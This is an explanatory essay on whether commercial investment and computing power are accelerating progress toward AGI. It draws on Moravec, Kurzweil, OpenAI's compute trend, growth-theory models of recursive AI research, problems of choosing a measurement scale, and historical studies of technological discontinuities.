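# Are commercial investment and abundant computing power accelerating progress toward AGI?

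## What it means for AI to accelerate, and why money and computing are thought to be the cause

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought. Some researchers have aimed from the start at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, uses a somewhat stricter definition, a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Technology companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, and many people believe that this money and the computing power it buys are speeding up progress toward AGI.

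That belief combines three claims: that AI is advancing, that growing money and computing power cause the advance, and that the advance is getting faster. Each needs different evidence, and any of them could be true while another is false.

### The basic terms

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which use large sets of adjustable numbers (weights) to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training a model means setting its weights. A program compares the network's outputs on examples with reference answers, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. Inference means running the trained model, which happens each time someone asks it to plan a trip or fix some code.

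Both activities use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The host of the AXRP podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) describes a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, the first and main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Recent models also use a lot of compute at inference, because they work through intermediate steps before answering.

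A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because no score can pass 100%, benchmark results tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. During the steep middle part, researchers can't tell from recent scores alone how soon the curve will level off.

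The claim that AI is advancing is the least disputed of the three. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. More recently, according to the 80,000 Hours article, AI models saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, just over a year after its release.

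### A small worked example

Imagine three research fields whose systems sit the same 100-point test every year. Spending is in millions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: spending | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Translation: score | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Vision: spending | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Vision: score | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
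| Robotics: spending | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Robotics: score | 20 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 70 |

Translation improves on a flat budget of ten million a year. Its researchers need that money, but since the budget doesn't grow, something else must explain the rise, such as better ideas. For vision, suppose that each doubling of spending adds ten points and that nothing else helps. Money then causes the whole rise, but progress stays steady at ten points a year even though spending doubles every year. Robotics speeds up, gaining 5, 10, 15 and then 20 points, with no extra money.

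The score rows for translation and vision are identical. Nobody could tell from the scores which of the two fields depends on its budget; for that one would have to see what happens when the budget changes. It is also easy to look at vision's spending, which rises by more dollars every year, and conclude that the field is accelerating, when only the spending is. (All of this counts progress in points. Counted in percentages, vision is slowing down, so any claim about speed needs a stated scale.)

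A field is cumulative when each advance builds on earlier ones. In a field that isn't, each generation throws out its predecessors' work and starts again, giving scores like 20, 30, 20, 30. Progress in a cumulative field can accelerate, stay steady or slow down, although people sometimes treat "cumulative" as the opposite of "accelerating". Translation, vision and robotics in the table could all be cumulative, but only robotics accelerates.

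### Moravec and the thirty-year freeze

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early and unusually concrete argument for the importance of computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He claimed that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as the machines available to researchers. He measured machines in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and estimated the brain's needs from the retina. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each of a million points, and robot vision programs took roughly 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, which he expected home computers to reach before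 2030.

Moravec argued that AI had progressed little during half a century of enormous improvement in computers because AI researchers hadn't had the improved computers. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest machines available. Then early hopes faded, military support fell sharply as the Vietnam war ended, and laboratories spent the 1970s using ageing computers of just under 1 MIPS. Funding recovered somewhat in the 1980s, but more groups shared it, and they bought cheaper machines of the same speed, first $100,000 Vaxes and later $10,000 Sun workstations. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer delivered 1 MIPS, and there was no reason to go any cheaper. From then on, as prices fell, researchers got faster machines instead, and the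 power available to an AI program reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec credited this increase for the machines that had begun to read text and recognise speech.

Moravec used computer chess as a comparison. Because chess was good publicity, computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the freeze, and chess ratings rose steadily from beginner level in 1956 to world-champion level in 1997. This suggests that computing power drove the improvement, but chess also suits a fast machine that checks millions of positions, and Moravec himself listed a handful of good ideas among the reasons for the improvement.

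In his account, research budgets determined what AI laboratories could buy, and commercial competition made computers better. He wrote that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way," observing that engineers in the mid-1970s had announced the end of chip progress and that the industry had then overcome every obstacle they named by spending money.

His contemporaries raised two objections. In the published commentary, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered. If the typical researcher's machine sets the pace, AI could be sped up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everybody else. If the pace depends on the largest machine available to any AI researcher, that is a different claim. Moravec (2004) recalled a more basic objection in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. His adviser John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, held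 that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Building a computer as powerful as the brain doesn't refute McCarthy, because Moravec's estimate covers hardware and assumes that somebody will write the very efficient programs to run on it.

### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology grows at a "double" exponential rate. Linear growth adds a fixed amount each year, and exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor. In double exponential growth, the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil attributed this pattern to two feedback loops. People use the more capable methods from one stage of progress to create the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, including commercial investment.

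Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart comparing the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote. He accepted that any single method of building computers eventually reaches its limits, but argued that another then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so a series of S-curves can add up to continued exponential growth. Assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade, he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure matches the total if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end (20 years of progress, then 40, then 80, and so on). If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which takes a sceptical view of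 his law of accelerating returns, cites his predictions of an AI that can do everything a human can in 2029 and the "Singularity", when people merge with machine intelligence, in 2045.

Kurzweil concluded more from the chart than it supports, because it measures the price of computing, which is an input to AI, and not AI itself. The argument that feedback speeds up progress is also incomplete. Kurzweil (2004) stated in *What's Your Law?* that each epoch has progressed more rapidly by building on the products of the previous one. But building on earlier work speeds up a field only if its tools improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. If both happen at the same rate, progress accumulates at a steady pace.

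### OpenAI and Sutton

Twenty years after Moravec's paper, OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, published *AI and compute* (2018). It settled Hanson's ambiguity by choosing one quantity, the compute used to train a single model, as the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. For example, AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the start of the series, trained for between five and six days on two graphics cards. Multiplying the number of cards by their speed, by 5.5 days and by an assumed one-third utilisation gives about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is some 10²⁰ operations. Counting the operations in the network directly gives 0.0054.

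OpenAI found that the computing power used to train the largest well-known AI results had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip capacity about every two years, would have produced only a sevenfold increase, which leaves a factor of roughly 40,000 to explain. Custom chips explain part of that. According to OpenAI, the main reason was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

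In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found two eras, with a doubling time of about two years before 2012 and 3.4 months after. This is hard to reconcile with Moravec's freeze, which OpenAI cites in a footnote without mentioning the conflict. Doubling every two years implies a rise of some 30,000 times between 1960 and 1990, when Moravec saw almost none. Moravec tracked the speed of a typical AI researcher's machine, while OpenAI counted all the operations in a training run, so running a slow computer for weeks raises the total. Longer runs could hardly explain so large a gap. But OpenAI's older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, its early data points are few, and it left out systems that did not learn from data, which received much of the period's funding. The freeze is best treated as a well-informed participant's account that still needs confirmation.

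OpenAI was fairly careful about what it concluded. It listed algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI and focused on compute because it is the easiest to measure. It wrote that more compute seemed to bring predictably better performance in many domains, though important results still came from modest amounts. This evidence belongs in the table's spending row for the vision field and doesn't show that AI itself had sped up.

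A year later, in *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued from history that general methods that make use of computation far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes hand-coded expertise look like the best way to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it win. The two techniques that can do so are search (trying out very many possibilities) and learning.

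He drew on four cases. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same approach succeeded in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers discarded their hand-designed edge and shape detectors once neural networks did better.

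Sutton's essay is relevant to what causes progress but hardly at all to whether progress is accelerating, since a steadily falling price of computation could produce steady progress. He also chose cases where methods that relied on computation had already succeeded, and somebody first had to come up with the ideas of search, self-play and neural networks. In his account, computation gets cheaper whatever AI researchers do, whereas OpenAI described people choosing to buy much more of it, which they could stop doing.

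### Four positions

The boldest position is that money and compute are accelerating progress toward AGI. The 80,000 Hours article makes a current case for it, reporting that the length of coding and related technical tasks that models can complete used to double every seven months and has doubled every four since 2024. It also says that AI systems may soon help enough with AI research to start a feedback loop much like Kurzweil's. This position requires a measured rise in the rate of progress and a reason to attribute that rise to money and compute rather than to a new idea that arrived at the same time.

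A more modest position is that money and compute sustain fast but steady progress. The same article notes that each tenfold increase in training compute has historically brought a steady gain in performance. If that pattern holds, inputs must keep multiplying just to maintain the pace. The need for real-world experience may also limit progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, which have to encounter failures on real roads before developers can fix them, and money can't eliminate that wait.

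Others think the effect is running out. Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing at such a rate would quickly become unaffordable. A later forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the largest training runs less than doubled in size between 2018 and 2021. These critics were right that the 3.4-month doubling would not last, but growth continued, and 80,000 Hours puts it at more than fourfold a year over the deep learning era. The 80,000 Hours article also argues that investment and the research workforce cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, after which AI must either sustain its own progress or slow down. It is therefore consistent to expect acceleration now and a slowdown later. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically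 before 2030.

The remaining position is that commercial money diverts research from AGI by drawing people and machines toward products and larger versions of existing methods. It resembles McCarthy's earlier view. If AGI still needs a theoretical breakthrough, building bigger data centres will not provide it, and may occupy people who would otherwise have looked for it. Rising benchmark scores cannot settle whether this position is right, because a field can improve quickly using methods that will never reach AGI.

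## What growth theory predicts when more money and computing are added

Several recent studies of AI progress start from an equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge. It comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, and one common way to write it is:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · S^λ

- A is the stock of knowledge. Studies of AI often use algorithmic efficiency for A: if a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, A has tripled.
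- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, or the flow of new knowledge per year.
- S is research effort, meaning the researchers and the computers on which they run experiments.
- θ is a constant that stands for how productive research in the field is overall.
- φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. At φ = 1, doubling A doubles the flow of new knowledge. Between 0 and 1 the flow rises less than in proportion, and below 0 it falls, because researchers have already found the easy ideas.
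- λ measures the return to extra effort at any one time. When λ is below 1, twice the effort brings less than twice the new knowledge, because people duplicate each other's work.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes the first exponent as 1 − β and calls the two drags on research "fishing out" and "stepping on toes".

Money enters the model through research effort, S. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the growth rate of research effort equals the growth rate of research spending minus the growth rate of the prices of what it buys. If companies double their budgets but this also doubles salaries and chip prices, S doesn't change.

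### Why growing effort gives steady progress

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, g_A:

g_A = θ · S^λ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose φ is below 1 and effort grows at a constant rate g_S. The top of the fraction then grows at λ·g_S and the bottom at (1−φ)·g_A. If the top grows faster, g_A rises, which makes the bottom grow faster too, until the two match. If the bottom grows faster, g_A falls until they match. Growth therefore settles where λ·g_S equals (1−φ)·g_A, which gives the steady rate:

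g_A = λ·g_S / (1−φ)

The result does not depend on θ or the size of S. A field with ten times the budget of another has more knowledge, but in the long run its knowledge grows no faster if both budgets rise by the same percentage each year. Effort must grow exponentially to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If effort stops growing, the growth rate of knowledge falls gradually toward zero.

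For technology as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4, 1 − φ = 2.4, and growth in research effort of about 4% a year, roughly the average from 1930 to 2015. The steady growth rate is then 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

Suppose that society doubles its research effort once, on top of the usual 4% growth. The growth rate of technology immediately jumps by 68% (a factor of 2 to the power 0.75) and then sinks back to 1.25%, leaving technology about 24% above its old path. With these numbers, a small boost takes about 23 years to lose half its effect on growth. In AI, if research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly assume, and λ is again 3/4, a small boost would lose half its effect in about ten months. A one-off increase in AI investment could therefore look like acceleration for only a year or two.

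The result depends on φ being below 1. In the growth models that Jones criticised, more researchers meant permanently faster growth, so a growing research force would have made growth accelerate indefinitely. He argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, likewise notes that growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers another possible formula, in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of effort and ideas never get harder to find. Under that formula, exponentially growing effort would produce a slow, continuing acceleration.

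### What would make progress accelerate

One way progress could accelerate is for effort to grow at a rising rate. For example, OpenAI found that one input, training compute, doubled faster after 2012. But a single rise in the growth rate of effort, g_S, only moves the field from one steady rate to a faster one. For acceleration to continue, g_S has to keep rising.

Commercial success could sustain a feedback loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which in turn produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly operating inside AI companies already, but they note that most of the companies' spending is funded by outside investors rather than revenue. Depending on what they expect, investors can therefore fund spending beyond what the models have earned, or cut it off.

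Research may also become easier. If somebody discovers a method that opens up many new improvements, θ rises, and progress speeds up and then returns to its earlier rate, much as it does after a one-off budget increase. Only a change in φ or λ raises the steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such spurts end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and researchers find a quick way to improve one of them. Even if they cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency only doubles, and further gains have to come from the other process.

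The remaining possibility is that AI joins the research effort. S then depends on A, because more efficient AI systems can do more research on the same chips. Ord describes the extreme case, in which AI does all the research and AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency. Putting that product in place of S gives:

dA/dt = θ · (compute)^λ · A^(φ+λ)

Even with compute fixed, growth now speeds up if φ + λ is greater than 1, or equivalently if λ/(1−φ) is greater than 1. This ratio, which also sets the steady rate, can be estimated by dividing how fast a technology improved in the past by how fast research on it grew. For technology as a whole, the estimate is 0.75/2.4, or about 0.31, which is far too low for growth to speed up. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be roughly tripling each year, which puts the ratio at about 1, too close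 to the threshold to tell whether growth would speed up.

### The feedback condition

Forethought illustrates the condition with a toy model. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware runs two AI researchers. Whether software progress then speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

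If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. If each takes exactly twice as many papers, efficiency doubles every two months indefinitely. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month, and keep getting shorter. These intervals add up to 8 months, by which time the toy model has gone through infinitely many doublings.

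Forethought summarises this in a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from hardware. If r is above 1, the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty and progress accelerates, while if r is below 1, progress slows. Each doubling takes 35% more time than the one before when r is 0.7, and 37% less time when r is 3.

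Estimates of r come from fields in which humans did the research. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and estimates of 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and 0.8 for computer chess. It then uses its judgement to raise its own figure to between 1 and 4, arguing that efficiency measurements miss new capabilities and several kinds of improvement that multiply together.

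The main objection is that experiments need compute. The historical estimates all come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, so hardware may have produced much of the progress credited to their ideas. Each increase in hardware may also have made new, easy improvements possible, and these would stop appearing once the hardware stopped growing. Even a million AI researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments.

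Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a laptop, each of them could run experiments at that scale. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones: OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. The first reply works only if the useful experiments stay the same size. If findings hold only at the largest scale, each informative experiment will still fill the whole data centre after the software improves, so the number of such experiments will barely rise. Forethought accepts part of the objection and lowers its guess for fixed hardware to between 0.5 and 2. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.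 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and leaves a full account of its role to later research.

These results assume a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues work out a different threshold for the present, when AI does part of it. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. One more ECI point corresponds to roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If r is about 1, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has made research 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, and this figure appears to be rising.

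The feedback matters even below the threshold. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, each gain produces a further gain about 60% as large, which produces another 60% as large as that, and the sum 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on comes to 2.5. If those figures held, algorithmic progress would eventually run at more than twice the pace it would have without AI's help. It would accelerate until it reached that pace, then stay there for as long as the other inputs kept growing.

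Even above the threshold, the time each round of improvement takes would limit acceleration. Ord points out that training a new model can take months. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, and each one improves AI by a constant percentage, growth speeds up until it reaches a faster exponential rate and then stays there until some other ceiling slows it. Forethought answers that efficiency gains can also shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make training runs three times shorter and systems ten times larger. That would postpone the limit, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring the length of a round arbitrarily close to zero.

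### A worked example with effective compute

Money also buys compute for the training run itself. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or the amount of compute someone using the old methods would need to get the same result. The example below uses illustrative round numbers, with training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold.

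Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. Performance has tended to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so it makes sense to count the pace in powers of ten. Fifteenfold is 1.18 powers of ten (10 to the power 1.18 is about 15). The table compares that with other rates of compute growth, holding efficiency growth at threefold a year.

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Powers of ten per year | Change in pace |
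|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 15x | 1.18 | – |
| 2.5x | 7.5x | 0.88 | 26% slower |
| None | 3x | 0.48 | 59% slower |
| 75x | 225x | 2.35 | Twice as fast |

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the pace stays constant at 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. Halving the growth factor for compute, from 5 to 2.5, slows the pace by only about a quarter. Doubling the pace is much harder, because effective compute would have to grow 225-fold (15 × 15) a year. If efficiency still grew threefold, compute would have to grow 75-fold. After two years at that rate, the largest training run would use 5,625 times as much compute as at the start, compared with 25 times on the original path. Doubling the pace through better methods alone would require efficiency to grow 45-fold a year.

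The example treats compute and methods as independent, but the objection about experiments gives a reason to doubt that. If slower compute growth slowed the discovery of better methods in the same proportion, both parts would fall by 43%, and so would the total. How much of the real gain comes from each has to be measured. Multiplying the two is only approximate if, as some studies find, new methods help large models more than small ones.

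### Diminishing returns in two examples

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave an example from an earlier generation of code-writing models. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-generated programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. By the same projection, a billion-dollar model would reach about 80% and a trillion-dollar model about 90%. Each percentage point gained costs $9 million in the first step, $180 million in the second, and about $100 billion in the last.

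CSET's projections assumed that budgets would grow while everything else stayed the same. Record pass rates were already higher than projected when CSET published them, because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models. The projections are too dated to show what current models can do, but they illustrate the difference between spending more on the same methods and finding methods that achieve more for the same money.

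A newer model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), makes a similar assumption about research. It follows competing laboratories from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where AI surpasses top human scientists in every domain. Gan assumes, rather than estimates, a research elasticity of 1/2, so quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. Compute in the model doubles every six months, so what Gan calls research capacity doubles every year.

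Even so, progress in Gan's model accelerates. The laboratories cover the first half of the capability index in about 15 months and the second half in about 3. Compute grows eightfold over those 18 months, but this makes research only about 2.8 times as fast. The rest of the acceleration comes from the assumption that AI systems at the end of the period make research ten times as productive as those at the start. Without that assumption, the same equation would put the halfway point about 11 months into the 18, a much milder acceleration.

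Inputs grow exponentially in both Gan's model and the Jones model. Gan's model produces this milder acceleration rather than steady growth because his equation has no term for ideas becoming harder to find. His index also runs from 0 to 1, and nothing outside the model determines which systems count as halfway. Relabeling the level reached after nine months as the midpoint would remove part of the acceleration without changing when any system arrives.

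### Why the answer depends on the scale

In the worked example, effective compute is 15 times its starting level after one year, 225 times after two and 3,375 times after three. On a linear vertical axis the curve gets steeper, because the yearly gains are 14, 210 and 3,150 times the starting level. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies by ten, the same numbers form a straight line that rises 1.18 steps a year. Growth at a constant percentage looks steady on a logarithmic axis and accelerating on a linear one, so two people can disagree about whether the same series is speeding up without either getting a fact wrong.

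Ord uses chess to show that the choice isn't always obvious. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which twice the strength means twice the odds of winning. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, like the steady climb Moravec described, so their odds against a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Either scale would be natural for a chess player to use.

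CSET's figures can likewise be restated as failure rates instead of pass rates, which makes the returns look much steadier. Gains in the pass rate shrink from 10 percentage points for the first tenfold increase in budget to 5 for the second and about 3 for each of the next three. The failure rate falls from 35% to 25%, then to 20%, and then to 10% after the last three increases. The first increase therefore removes 29% of the remaining failures, and each later one removes about 20%.

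For AI in general the problem is harder, because general capability has no natural unit to plot on the vertical axis. A test score can show that one model is better than another at the test, but it can show how much better only if equal gains in score reflect equal gains in skill. Nothing ensures that going from 40% to 50% takes the same improvement as going from 80% to 90%. The tested skill would also need a fixed relation to general capability, which combines many skills, and people disagree about how to weight them. Combining many benchmarks into one index doesn't solve the problem, because the distances between models then depend on the statistical method. As Ord notes, even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, it would still be unclear which numbers to assign to them.

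The same problem affects measures with familiar units. The task lengths that 80,000 Hours cites come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and measures a task's length by how long a human needs to do it. If progress is measured in minutes, each doubling adds about as much as the entire earlier history of AI, which is hard to accept as a measure of capability. Counting doublings instead makes progress steady as long as the doubling time stays the same. Ord observes that the measure could in principle rise to infinity once a model stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

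One reasonable response is for forecasters to agree in advance on a scale for judging progress, such as ECI points per year. They could then check whether the rate of progress on that scale has risen, and nobody could pick a different scale afterwards to suit a conclusion. The scale may still be a poor measure of what people care about, and a change in the mix of tests can alter the trend as easily as a change in the models.

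It also helps to choose units that mean something outside AI, such as the hours of work a system saves or the cost of getting a fixed job done. These measure something narrower, but that may be all someone needs to decide whether to hire or invest. Another such unit is years of earlier progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that a decade of rapidly growing AI research effort could raise the level of technology about fiftyfold, equal to more than 300 years on the default path. (At 1.25% a year, a fiftyfold rise does take a little over 300 years.) This comparison doesn't depend on how anyone numbers levels of technology, because it uses only the times at which the two paths reach the same level. But the default path beyond the present is itself an extrapolation, and making one requires a scale.

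Evidence of gradual acceleration is always open to dispute, because smoothly stretching the axis can turn a gentle curve into a straight line. A sudden change in slope is easier to detect because it remains visible however the axis is smoothly stretched. The ratio of the slope just after the change to the slope just before it is the same on a linear axis, a logarithmic axis or any other smooth rescaling. With only a few noisy data points a year, though, a sudden change and a gradual one can look much the same.

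## How historians tell a rapid period from a steady one

Historians have argued for about a century over whether technology advances in leaps or in small steps. Each account implies a different sign of acceleration, so the same decade can look rapid on one and steady on another. More recently, researchers have tested long records of cost and performance, and their methods give some idea of how large a change must be to count as more than luck.

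### Leaps and small steps

In *The Sociology of Invention* (1935), the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan described an invention as a long build-up of small details with no clear start or finish. His favourite example was the ship, which builders altered piece by piece over thousands of years. If he was right, progress speeds up when people add useful details more often, and a single celebrated machine is poor evidence of a speed-up.

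The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher gave individual insight a larger role in *A History of Mechanical Inventions* (1929, revised 1954), but he too thought that a major invention combines many earlier ones. In his scheme, somebody notices a problem, earlier work supplies the pieces of a solution, somebody sees how they fit, and a long period of revision makes the result usable. James Watt's steam engine follows this pattern. Thomas Newcomen's engines had pumped water out of mines since 1712, but they wasted fuel because they heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke. While repairing a model of one, Watt thought in 1765 of condensing the steam in a separate vessel. He needed about ten more years and John Wilkinson's new machine for boring accurate cylinders before he could sell engines. Usher's scheme suggests that a large budget may shorten the revision without making insights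 more frequent.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they all accept. When too many results fail to fit the framework, a revolution replaces it. This makes speed hard to measure across a revolution, because the new framework changes which problems matter. For example, someone counting improvements to hand-designed edge detectors would have thought progress in computer vision was collapsing just as neural networks made the field much better.

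In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguished macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, which are small improvements to existing techniques. He credited microinventions with most of the gains in productivity, but thought they would bring diminishing returns without new macroinventions. On this account, a rapid period begins with a macroinvention and lasts until people have made most of the improvements it allows.

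In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton objected to dating technologies by their invention. He argued that historians should look at what people use and how much better it is than the alternatives. The German army of the Second World War, for example, depended heavily on horses for transport, though it is remembered for its tanks and rockets. By Edgerton's standard, a more capable machine that few people use has changed little so far, and the important acceleration may come decades after the invention.

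People looking back tend to see steady work as a leap. They remember Watt and forget Newcomen because it is easier to attach a date and an inventor's name to a finished machine than to decades of adjustments to valves and cylinders. Kuhn described the opposite distortion in science textbooks, which make revolutions look like steady growth by presenting earlier scientists as if they had been working on today's questions. A preference for leaps may also mislead forecasters. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges that the breakthrough forecasts of MIT's *Technology Review* were poor, and suggests watching components that improve rapidly over decades, such as integrated circuits.

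### Converting a jump into years of progress

Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts checked supposed leaps against historical records in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). They picked a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person can gin in a day, fitted a curve to its earlier values, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate would have brought the same gain.

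AI Impacts measured a jump in progress by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600, then reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years, called those of at least 100 years "large", and called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie plainly outside it.

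The size of a jump depends heavily on how fast things were moving before. If the measure had been rising by 20 units a year, the same 200 units would be ten years of progress in five, a jump too small to count. The most spectacular figures therefore tend to follow long periods of near-stagnation. AI Impacts values the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, at 2,085 years, because until then messages had crossed the ocean only as fast as ships. (That cable failed within weeks, and lasting service began only in 1866, so Edgerton would date the change eight years later than the speed record does.)

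Across 38 trends, the group found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 large ones. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all 14. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, contained at least one. Because the group chose trends that looked likely to jump, that share is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Even in these trends, large robust jumps supplied only about 14% of the progress on average, so most of it came from the small steps Gilfillan described.

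Several famous advances were not jumps of this kind. Penicillin didn't bring US syphilis deaths down more than ten years ahead of trend. AlexNet didn't reduce image recognition errors that far ahead of trend either, although that comparison rests on only two earlier years of competition results. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts one chess advance, in 2007, at a little over five years ahead.

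Whether progress appears to jump can depend on the curve used for the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876 shows eleven jumps, each between ten and a hundred years ahead of the trend, when the trend is a straight line or an exponential. It shows none when the trend is a hyperbolic curve, on which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. A researcher who chooses the curve after looking at the data can therefore report either sudden leaps or one smooth acceleration.

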